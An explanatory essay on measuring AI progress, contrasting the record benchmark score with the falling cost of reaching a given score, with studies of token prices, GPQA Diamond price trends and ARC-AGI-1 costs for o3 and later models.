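# The best score and the cheapest way to reach a given score: two frontiers of AI progress

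## Two measures of progress: the best score and the cost of a given score

Two common measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are the best result that any system has achieved so far and the amount of computing or money needed to reach a result that some system has already achieved. The two often improve together, but one can improve without the other. A record may come from a system that hardly anyone can afford to run, and in a year without records, the previous year's best result may still become affordable for a small company. A forecast or a law that tracks one measure can therefore go badly wrong about the other.

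Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and usually report the percentage of correct answers. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty and tends to saturate within months or a few years, meaning that the best models all come close to full marks and their scores no longer carry much information. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 38 benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

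### Dominance and the two frontiers

A plot can show each system as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. System A dominates system B if A scores at least as high, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Someone who cares only about score and cost has no reason to pick B. The systems that no other system dominates form the cost-capability frontier, which economists would call the Pareto frontier of cost and score. Along this frontier, a higher score always costs more. The absolute capability frontier is a single height on the same plot, the highest score any system has reached by a given date, whatever it cost.

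Suppose one system scores 40 at $1 per task, another scores 50 at $10, and a third scores 45 at $20. The record is 50, and the system that holds it dominates the one scoring 45. If a company then releases a system that scores 50 at $2, the record stays at 50, but the cost-capability frontier moves and the $10 system drops off it. If the new system instead scores 52 at $500, the record rises, but nothing changes for anyone with less than $500 to spend per task. The two frontiers always meet at one point, the top right end of the cost-capability frontier, because the cheapest system that holds the record is there.

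### Four units of cost

Whether one system dominates another depends on how cost is measured. One measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate for language models is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies this estimate to 809 models. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their count is another measure of cost, because it determines how much memory the model needs and, roughly, how much arithmetic it does per token when it is used.

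These two axes separate easily. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and so does a model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. On training compute they tie. On parameter count one is ten times cheaper, and it will stay cheaper for every token it ever writes. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which loosens the link.)

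Distillation makes training compute harder to count. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student's own training run can use little compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used for the teacher. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their estimate of training efficiency.

People who rent a model over the internet see neither training compute nor, in many cases, a parameter count. They see a price per token, or rather two prices, one for the tokens they send and a higher one for the tokens the model writes. What they pay in the end is the price per task:

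cost of a task = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes many tokens. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and users pay for those steps as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that, across runs with reasoning switched on, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of inference cost, the cost of running a trained model.

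*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with what they cost to run on nine benchmarks. For a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, the list price was $3.50 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but running the full set of tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. One competition mathematics question shows why. Both models solved it with final answers of about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. At output prices of $14 per million tokens for GPT-5.2 and $3 for Gemini, the question cost about 1.4 cents with GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents with Gemini.

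Such reversals occurred in 55 of the 252 comparisons between pairs of models. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without charging for reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8. Adding the input price to the output price gives a crude index, since few workloads use equal numbers of input and output tokens, but Gemini 3 Flash was cheaper than GPT-5.2 on both prices, so any weighting would have ranked it as cheaper. In a May 2026 revision that covered twelve tasks, Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of comparisons. They traced these partly to reasoning tokens and partly to the number of steps models took when working as agents, which carry out a task through repeated actions.

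Price per task also depends on how people run a model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gives costs for models working as data agents, at list prices of 6 October 2026. In baseline runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, about 150 times as much as GLM, a Chinese model, at $0.055. Adding multi-agent orchestration, in which several agents share the work, multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. A single model can therefore appear as several points on a plot of score against price per task, one for each way of running it, and some may dominate others.

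### Why capabilities spread while large investors stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a small formal model of how the two frontiers move. Money buys training compute, and algorithms turn training compute into performance. If H stands for what hardware delivers per investment i, and A for what algorithms make of the resulting operations, then performance is

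p = f(i) = A(H(i))

Both parts improve with time. Chips for machine learning have doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and from 2012 to 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. So at any level of investment, next year's performance exceeds this year's:

fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i)

Two effects follow from this inequality, given that more money also buys more performance at any one date. The same budget trains a better model next year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. If a level of performance takes a million dollars to reach today, a million dollars will overshoot it next year, so a smaller sum will be enough. This is the access effect. On a plot of performance against investment, the two effects are the same movement of the curve, described as a shift upwards or a shift to the left. *Social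 and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) introduced the terms "performance effect" and "access effect" for the amount of training data a system needs. The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

To work out who benefits from efficiency improvements, Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes a threshold, and developers with large, moderate and very small budgets. At first, none of them can reach the threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the developers with moderate budgets, and eventually an individual. By then the large investor has a better model, because it has benefited from the same improvements. At any given date, all developers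 face the same relationship between spending and performance, so the one with the most money can reach the highest performance.

This conclusion assumes that budgets stay constant, that everybody gets each improvement at once, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The same paper later relaxes these assumptions. In practice, leading companies have raised their budgets much faster than others (GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million) and have stopped publishing many of their methods. Both changes widen their lead. Open-weight models narrow it, because developers with small training budgets can download the models' parameters and run them.

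A ceiling on performance changes the outcome more. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have had little room to improve on that since. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leaders while the access effect continues for everyone else, so the followers catch up. The ceiling can be technical, when the data hold no more information about the task, or practical, when accuracy still rises but users no longer notice. For example, a voice control that only has to recognise a few fixed commands gains nothing from recognising rare words better. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for contests such as algorithmic trading, where even a small lead can bring most of the profit.

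No benchmark score can exceed 100%, and Ho and colleagues point out that faulty questions often make the real maximum somewhat lower. Once a benchmark saturates, its absolute capability frontier stops moving even if the underlying ability keeps improving, and only the cost-capability frontier can still move.

### Catch-up and frontier algorithmic progress

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two quantities that correspond loosely to the access and performance effects. Catch-up progress is how fast the training compute needed to match an already reached score falls. It is the access effect measured in compute instead of dollars, so cheaper chips do not count towards it. Frontier algorithmic progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best achievable score for a given growth in compute. It is the performance effect at the largest budgets.

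Only catch-up progress can be observed directly, because it is calculated entirely from models that exist. The calculation uses each model's release date, score and estimated training compute. One picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then tracks the least compute any later model has needed to reach it. Published rates differ widely, partly because they depend on the score chosen. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites work on image recognition in which the time for the required compute to halve varied by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy chosen.

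Frontier algorithmic progress is the part of a new record that comes from better methods. Measuring it requires knowing what the old methods would have scored with the same compute, but nobody pays for a record-sized training run with outdated methods. If somebody had paid for such a run at the time, the resulting model would have been the first to reach its score, and cheaper models that later matched it would count as catch-up.

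The usual substitute is to take a family of smaller models built to the same recipe, fit a curve and extrapolate. Ho and colleagues fitted

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the return to more compute and b rises as methods improve. They had only three families of Meta's Llama models from which to estimate k. The values ran from 0.12 to 0.20, and that spread, with the other uncertainty in the fit, left the yearly saving in compute anywhere between nothing and fiftyfold.

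Even with perfect data, algorithmic progress could be measured in two ways. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* contrasts the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match the performance of 2024 methods with the compute that 2024 methods save in matching the performance of 2020 methods. The two figures may differ. Catch-up data can be used to measure the saving, but not how far the older methods would have gone with more compute.

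Mertens and colleagues estimated what drove each frontier between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They found that the best score rose mainly because developers used more compute. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from the best model of the first year (a Llama model with 70 billion parameters) to the best at the end (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and the share of performance that their regression assigns to scale rose from 77% to 88%. They also tracked a low fixed score, 15% after a correction for guessing. The least compute that any major developer used to reach it fell by a factor of 50 because of better methods, some shared across the field and some particular to one company. The comparison of best scores uses only two models, and the data predate most of today's reasoning models.

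### An invented score curve

A made-up curve shows when catch-up progress is a good guide to the record. Suppose that

score = 20 + 10 × log10(training compute / 10^23 FLOP)

and that the largest training run anyone can afford is 10^26 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and the largest run scores 50. Then someone finds a method that makes every operation worth ten of the old ones. In the table below, one column has this gain at every scale. In the last column the gain is tenfold up to 10^24 FLOP, shrinks steadily above that and is gone at 10^26.

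| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, old methods | Score, tenfold gain at every scale | Score, gain only at small scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 10^24 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 10^25 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 10^26 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

If the gain applies at every scale, a score of 50 takes 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, and the largest run scores 60, which would have taken 10^27 FLOP with the old methods. An observer who saw the compute for a score of 30 fall tenfold could have predicted the new record correctly, even by looking only at models trained with little compute. A developer with 10^24 FLOP moves from 30 to 40 and remains 20 points behind the leader, as in the account of Pilz and colleagues. If the benchmark had a ceiling at 55, the leader would stop there, a rival with 10^25 FLOP would reach 50, and another tenfold gain would bring the rival to 55 as well.

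If the gain is confined to small scale, someone tracking small models still sees scores of 30 and 40 reached with a tenth of the compute they used to take. But the record stays at 50, and a score of 50 still takes 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who assumes the tenfold reduction applies to the largest run will predict a record of 60, which is 10 points too high. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, a uniform gain raises b and leaves k unchanged, whereas a gain that varies with scale also changes k. They assumed a uniform gain because they had too little data to test for anything else.

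Catch-up at low scores can also understate progress at the top. If a gain grows with scale, the compute needed to reach a low score hardly falls while the best score climbs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, relying on extrapolation, that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers on which today's language models run. The other was a new balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. If that is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from developers training ever larger models with a few old ones. A saving measured on small models would also need to be checked at large scale before anyone uses it to calculate "effective compute", which is a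 model's training compute multiplied by its efficiency gain over a reference method.

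## GPQA Diamond: a fixed score gets cheaper while the record gets more expensive

Companies publish their token prices, and some evaluators publish how many tokens a model used on a benchmark, so outsiders can calculate the price of a score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) does this for models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. It finds that the price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

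Their largest sample covers GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, because its writers wanted questions that were hard to answer with a search engine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The other two benchmarks are OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

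### Building a price from tokens and archived web pages

The token counts came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models and records the tokens they use, including reasoning tokens. Epoch often runs a benchmark 8 to 16 times, so Gundlach and colleagues divided the totals by the number of runs. The prices came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and the providers that sell access to them. Its past prices are hard to get, so the team collected old copies of its pages from the Internet Archive. For each date they took the lowest input price and the lowest output price, which nearly always came from the same provider.

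Gundlach and colleagues entered a model in the data again when its price changed, which gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. They dropped models with a price of zero, which they took for promotional offers. They also left out price increases, which mostly happened when a cheap provider stopped hosting an old model. This omission biases the data slightly towards falling prices, since a customer who still needed the old model had to pay more. Besides resting on fewer prices, the SWE-bench costs are less reliable because models that work on software reread a lot of stored text at a discount. No record of the old discounted prices survives, so the researchers used current ones.

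To follow the cost-capability frontier, Gundlach and colleagues then removed any model if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower benchmark price. The remaining models all extended the frontier when they appeared, though later models have overtaken many of them. The GPQA Diamond sample has 53 data points.

### How fast a given score became cheaper

For each benchmark, they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date

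The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 75% to 90% counts as much as one from 50% to 75%. In the equation, β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs on the same date, and β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. The table gives β₂ as a yearly factor, with 90% intervals in brackets. A factor of 5 means a score that cost $5 a year ago costs $1 now.

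| Benchmark | Undominated models | All models | Undominated open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) | too few models |

The SWE-bench figure for undominated models is based on 13 data points. At the low end of its interval, prices would be rising by almost half each year, so it is unclear from these data whether fixing software got cheaper. Prices clearly fell on the other two benchmarks, but the exact rates are uncertain.

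Prices fell more slowly when dominated models stayed in the sample. Gundlach and colleagues think the developers of those models were aiming for other things, such as speed or abilities the three benchmarks do not test. A customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough gets the faster price decline, but one who stays with a single supplier may not.

The regression also assumes one rate for all scores on a benchmark, but the rates differ widely. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA score and followed the cheapest ones in each band, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Something that costs $1 today would cost 3 cents a year later at the first rate, 59 cents at the second, and 19 cents at the pooled rate.

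They suggest that stronger models may have gained more from distillation or from mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The age of a score probably matters too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but by only 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). One explanation they offer is that a company can charge a premium for something nobody else sells until competitors arrive and the technology improves. Models had only recently reached the scores in the highest GPQA band, so prices there were probably still in this early period of rapid decline.

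### What is left after competition and hardware

A price can fall because sellers accept lower margins, because chips get cheaper, or because a task takes fewer operations. To isolate the last cause, Gundlach and colleagues started with open-weight models. Any provider can host these, so they reasoned that competition keeps the price close to the cost of running the chips. Among undominated open models, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME.

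They then removed the contribution of hardware. The cost of a fixed amount of computing performance had been falling by about 30% a year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing the overall fall in price by this factor leaves 3.2 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on AIME. These are their estimates of algorithmic progress in inference, which here includes better training data and distillation as well as new model designs.

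The difference between open and closed models serves as an estimate of the effect of competition. On GPQA Diamond the difference is small, since prices for all undominated models fell only slightly faster than prices for open ones (5.3 against 4.6). On AIME it is much larger (11.7 against 4.7). Closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA also had a sudden price drop that open models did not, which again looks more like the result of competition than of technology.

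The threefold figure depends heavily on open-model prices staying close to cost. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) dates a break in the price trend to May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its V2 model at $0.14 per million tokens and set off price competition across borders. Du's test uses only 60 prices, but the date falls at the start of the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. More recently, Fortune (2026) described a price war between DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If hosts of open models also cut their margins, some of the threefold fall came from competition rather than efficiency.

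The threefold gain applies to the best open models at each price, not to the typical open model on sale. Across all open models, the GPQA price fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. With the hardware correction, that factor drops to 0.85, which means the price rose slightly.

### Why the record costs more every year

While fixed scores became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the model with the record score became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year across the three benchmarks. They don't give a separate figure for each benchmark, and the range is based on only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks.

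Both trends can hold at once because the record is a higher score each year. Suppose the record is 60%, and running the benchmark with the record-holding model costs $10. Over the next year, the cost of reaching any given score falls to a fifth, so 60% now costs $2. A new model scores 80%, but it is larger and reasons for longer. Running the benchmark with it would have cost $300 at the old prices and now costs $60, six times as much as the old record did.

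In general,

change in the record's price = extra inference at old prices ÷ fall in the price of a fixed score

If the price of a fixed score falls fivefold each year while the price of the record score rises 3-fold to 18-fold, each year's record takes 15 to 90 times as much inference as the last, valued at the previous year's prices. On a plot of score against cost, the whole frontier shifts left, while developers extend its top end to the right by more than that shift.

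A company that spends $1,000 a month on the best available model can expect to get the same quality for $100 to $200 a month a year later. If it needs next year's best model for the same amount of work, these trends put its monthly bill between $3,000 and $18,000. If that company budgeted from the headline rate, it would plan for a lower bill when the trends point to a higher one.

A record that depends on a lot of inference is also harder to make widely available than one that depends on an expensive training run. A developer pays for training once and can share the cost among all its customers, but inference costs money on every task, so, as Epoch AI points out, having more users does not dilute its cost. Gundlach and colleagues worry that access to the best models, which many ordinary consumers can use today, could narrow to people and organisations with large budgets. Developers would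 bear the cost too, because reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, needs huge numbers of attempts.

The average cost of running a benchmark independently stayed flat or rose over the period, whatever the score. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars.

### How much of the progress went with higher spending

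Gundlach and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with rising inference prices. To estimate this, they turned the regression around and explained the score by the date, first alone and then together with the price:

logit(score) = α + β × date

logit(score) = α + β′ × date + γ × log(price)

If β′ is much smaller than β, a good part of the apparent progress over time went together with higher spending.

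Among undominated models, the date coefficient is 1.30 when the regression leaves out price and 0.68 when it includes it. This 48% drop supports the claim of about half. From a starting score of 50%, the higher coefficient implies a score of 79% a year later, and the lower one implies 66%. Among all models, the coefficient drops from 0.96 to 0.59, or just under 40%.

The seven record setters give a different result. Their date coefficient is 1.00 in both versions, and their price coefficient is close to zero. This is only weak evidence that none of the progress in the record went with higher prices, because there are few models and each, by definition, scores higher than the one before. Score and date therefore rise together almost perfectly, and date alone explains 97% of the variation, which leaves almost nothing for price to explain. The undominated models, by contrast, include cheap and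 expensive ones at the same date, so the regression can compare them.

The claim about half of the progress therefore applies to the cost-capability frontier, where scores rose partly because developers added more expensive models. Seven data points are too few to show whether the absolute capability frontier would have risen more slowly at a constant price.

Gundlach and colleagues write that the trend for record setters is 48% higher than the cost-adjusted trend. That figure compares the uncorrected coefficient for record setters (1.00) with the corrected coefficient for undominated models (0.68), so it combines the effect of changing the sample with the effect of correcting for price. It matches the 48% drop within the undominated sample only by coincidence. Their corresponding figures for SWE-bench Verified (12%) and AIME (14%) have the same problem.

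Within the undominated samples, price makes less difference on AIME, where the date coefficient falls from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it falls from 1.1 to 0.89. A simpler check, using only models below a given price, gives a similar result. Progress on GPQA Diamond levels off, while on AIME a model that costs $0.10 to run reaches about the score that a $1.00 model had three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that mathematics and programming gained more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly raise the price of using a model.

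None of these regressions establishes that spending causes higher scores. Companies can charge more for a better model, so the higher score may be the cause of the higher price. List prices also include a profit margin on top of computing costs, which makes them an imperfect measure of the amount of inference.

### Open models at the cheap end, closed models at the top

In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the low- and mid-cost part of the GPQA frontier, while closed models mostly held the highest-scoring part. Comparisons of best scores alone had put open models a few months to a year behind closed ones. When cost is also considered, open models are ahead over much of the range, and only customers who need the highest scores have to buy a closed model.

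Among open models, dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were the cheapest way to reach a low score. They stopped improving at about 60% correct, and above that mixture-of-experts models were the cheapest. Gundlach and colleagues caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often also newer, so their design may not fully explain the difference.

Few businesses choose models by this ranking. Fortune reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a platform for managing company spending, use open-source or Chinese models, so most evidently care about more than score and list price.

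### Why other estimates of falling prices differ so much

Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Most of the studies hold a benchmark score constant, but they count different things as the price.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found the fastest price declines in a 2025 study. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) summarizes their results: between April 2023 and March 2025, the price per token at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Because this price doesn't account for how many tokens a model writes, it can fall while the bill for the same work rises.

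Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower partly because token use has grown. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data begin a year later, so they miss what may have been an unusually fast start. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* gives an often-quoted figure for those early years, when the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of about 19-fold a year.

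Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, measures the full cost of answering a benchmark question. For each score and date, it uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye break this down into yearly falls of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The mathematics figure lies within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for AIME, so the two studies are consistent on that subject. Roodman and Bye also extend the trend back to 2021, using coarser evidence for the years before 2023.

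Their example from GPQA Diamond is more dramatic. A score of 75% cost 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model in early 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, just under 18 months later. (Roodman and Bye call the first model o3 but date it to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April.) They put the fall at 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year. That is six times their average rate and typical only of scores that models have just reached. The 75% is adjusted for guessing, which would score 25% on average, and corresponds to the raw threshold of 81.25% given in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, since (81.25 − 25) / (100 − 25) is 75%.

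Any method that fixes a benchmark score treats all models with that score as equally good. If developers tune newer, cheaper models to well-known benchmarks, part of the measured fall in cost is an illusion. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman conclude that tuning alone cannot explain their result.

Zhu instead measures a price index like those that statistical agencies compile for computers. The simplest such index follows each model's own list price from month to month. It misses most of the change in this market because quality improves through new models. If a company sells a model for $1 and then releases a much better one at the same price, the index doesn't change. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this simple index fell by just 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%.

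Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then regressed list prices per token on capability and month. The month effects form an index of price at constant capability. In the version dated November 2026, this index falls by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which is about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. The average list price rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline came from better models selling at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

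The result depends a lot on the measure of capability. Zhu flagged six benchmarks on which scores looked inflated, possibly because models had seen the questions in training. Removing these benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but in one variant the yearly fall shrank from 0.89 to 0.38. The index depends on the size of the gaps between models, which can differ between two capability scales even when both rank the models in the same order.

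Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but had too little data to establish a fall. The log price rises by 0.31 a year in one version of the estimate and falls by 0.48 in another, and both intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis had measured the number of tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they cannot confirm or refute the 13-fold figure. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

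| Estimate | Held constant | Price counted | Period | Yearly fall (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Benchmark score | Per token | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Per benchmark run, undominated models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME |
| Roodman and Emberson | Benchmark score | Per question, cheapest model and setting | Since 2023 | About 13 |
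| Zhu | Capability across many benchmarks | Per token, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu | Capability across many benchmarks | Per task | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

Measuring price per token rather than per task helps explain why Cottier and colleagues found faster price declines than Gundlach and colleagues. It cannot explain Zhu's low figure, which is also per token. A more likely reason is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that a buyer looking for the lowest price would never choose, while the other studies track the cheapest models at a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues also found slower declines when they included dominated models, which supports this explanation.

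This does not fully explain the difference. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two fixed capability levels, the median and the upper quartile of the models on sale in January 2025. Its price per token fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year, respectively. Both levels were well below the record, and prices tend to fall more slowly at such levels. The period also leaves out 2023 and 2024. Nobody has yet run the two methods on the same models and months to see how much of the difference remains.

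All these estimates use list prices, and large customers often pay less. List prices of existing models hardly moved for most of Zhu's period, but they began to change in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to PYMNTS. Fortune reported in September that the effective price businesses pay had fallen since 1 August by 38% for OpenAI's models and 22% for Anthropic's. This measure does not hold quality constant, so part of the fall may come from customers switching to smaller models.

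## ARC-AGI-1 and open models: how long a record takes to become cheap

Outsiders can track the cost of matching a particular record on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, because its organisers have published costs alongside scores since December 2024. Average price trends do not show this. That month's record cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. Fourteen months later, Google released a model that beat it for about fifty cents per puzzle.

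Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in every closed shape, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without training, but for years language models barely could. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) lists scores of 0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, 2% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Scores for OpenAI's first reasoning models then rose from 21% to about 50% before the end of 2024.

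### One record, three prices

In December 2024 OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 puzzles that the foundation keeps unpublished. The system scored 75.7% in a low-compute setting, with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% in a high-compute setting, with 1,024 samples. The high-compute setting scored 12 points higher but used about 170 times as many tokens, 57 million per puzzle instead of 335,000.

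OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so the foundation had to assume one, and it has since changed the assumption twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an early figure of $6,677 for running the low setting on 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, which works out at $60 per million. In March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, which Sherwood News called the most expensive model in the industry, and in December 2025 to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million. Multiplying the token counts by each price gives the cost per puzzle:

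| Price in use from | Per million tokens | Low setting (75.7%) | High setting (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

News reports usually round the first two figures for the high setting to $3,000 and $30,000, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* does. The system, the puzzles and the number of tokens are the same in every row. One entry in the foundation's table, $167 per public puzzle for the low setting, still seems to use the March price. At $80 per million tokens, it would be $22.

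The high setting scored 87.5%, higher than any earlier result, but qualified for neither the foundation's leaderboard nor its $1 million prize. The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so the 75.7% result took first place. The prize has a threshold of 85%, but only efficient, open-source systems can win it.

A leaderboard with a spending limit tracks the cost-capability frontier only up to that limit, so anyone who read it in early 2025 as a list of the best scores would have put the record 12 points too low. Because of the limit, a system's place also depends on the assumed token price. At $600 per million tokens, running the 100 puzzles at the low setting costs about $20,000, twice the limit.

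The foundation had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. At the latest prices, o3's low setting cost five times as much as a person, and its high setting 900 times as much. Cheaper programs were already doing well. According to ARC Prize, a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, could score 81%. The ensemble was tested on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but o3's low setting may never have been on the cost-capability frontier.

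### From $4,560 to $0.52

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the one the foundation had tested. The tested model, which set the record, was never sold, so its cost remains an estimate.

OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, released at the same time, scored 21% at about five cents per puzzle. The Decoder reports that o1-pro had needed roughly $11 for a comparable result, 220 times as much. (Interconnects reports about 50% for o1-pro, so the comparison probably uses a lower reasoning setting.) The 220-fold ratio overstates how much cheaper the score had become, because OpenAI's earlier o1-preview had already reached 21% in 2024, and a buyer who wanted only that score had little reason to choose the most expensive model on the market.

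In December 2025 the foundation verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at about $12 per puzzle. This beat the score that the high setting of the o3 preview had reached a year before, at about 1/380 of the cost. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives its verified score as 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, about a tenth of what the foundation paid people. The high setting of the o3 preview had cost $4,560 per puzzle, so the cost fell about 8,800-fold in 14 months, or 2,400-fold a year. The total fall would be 6,500-fold using the original price for o3, and 65,000-fold using the March 2025 price.

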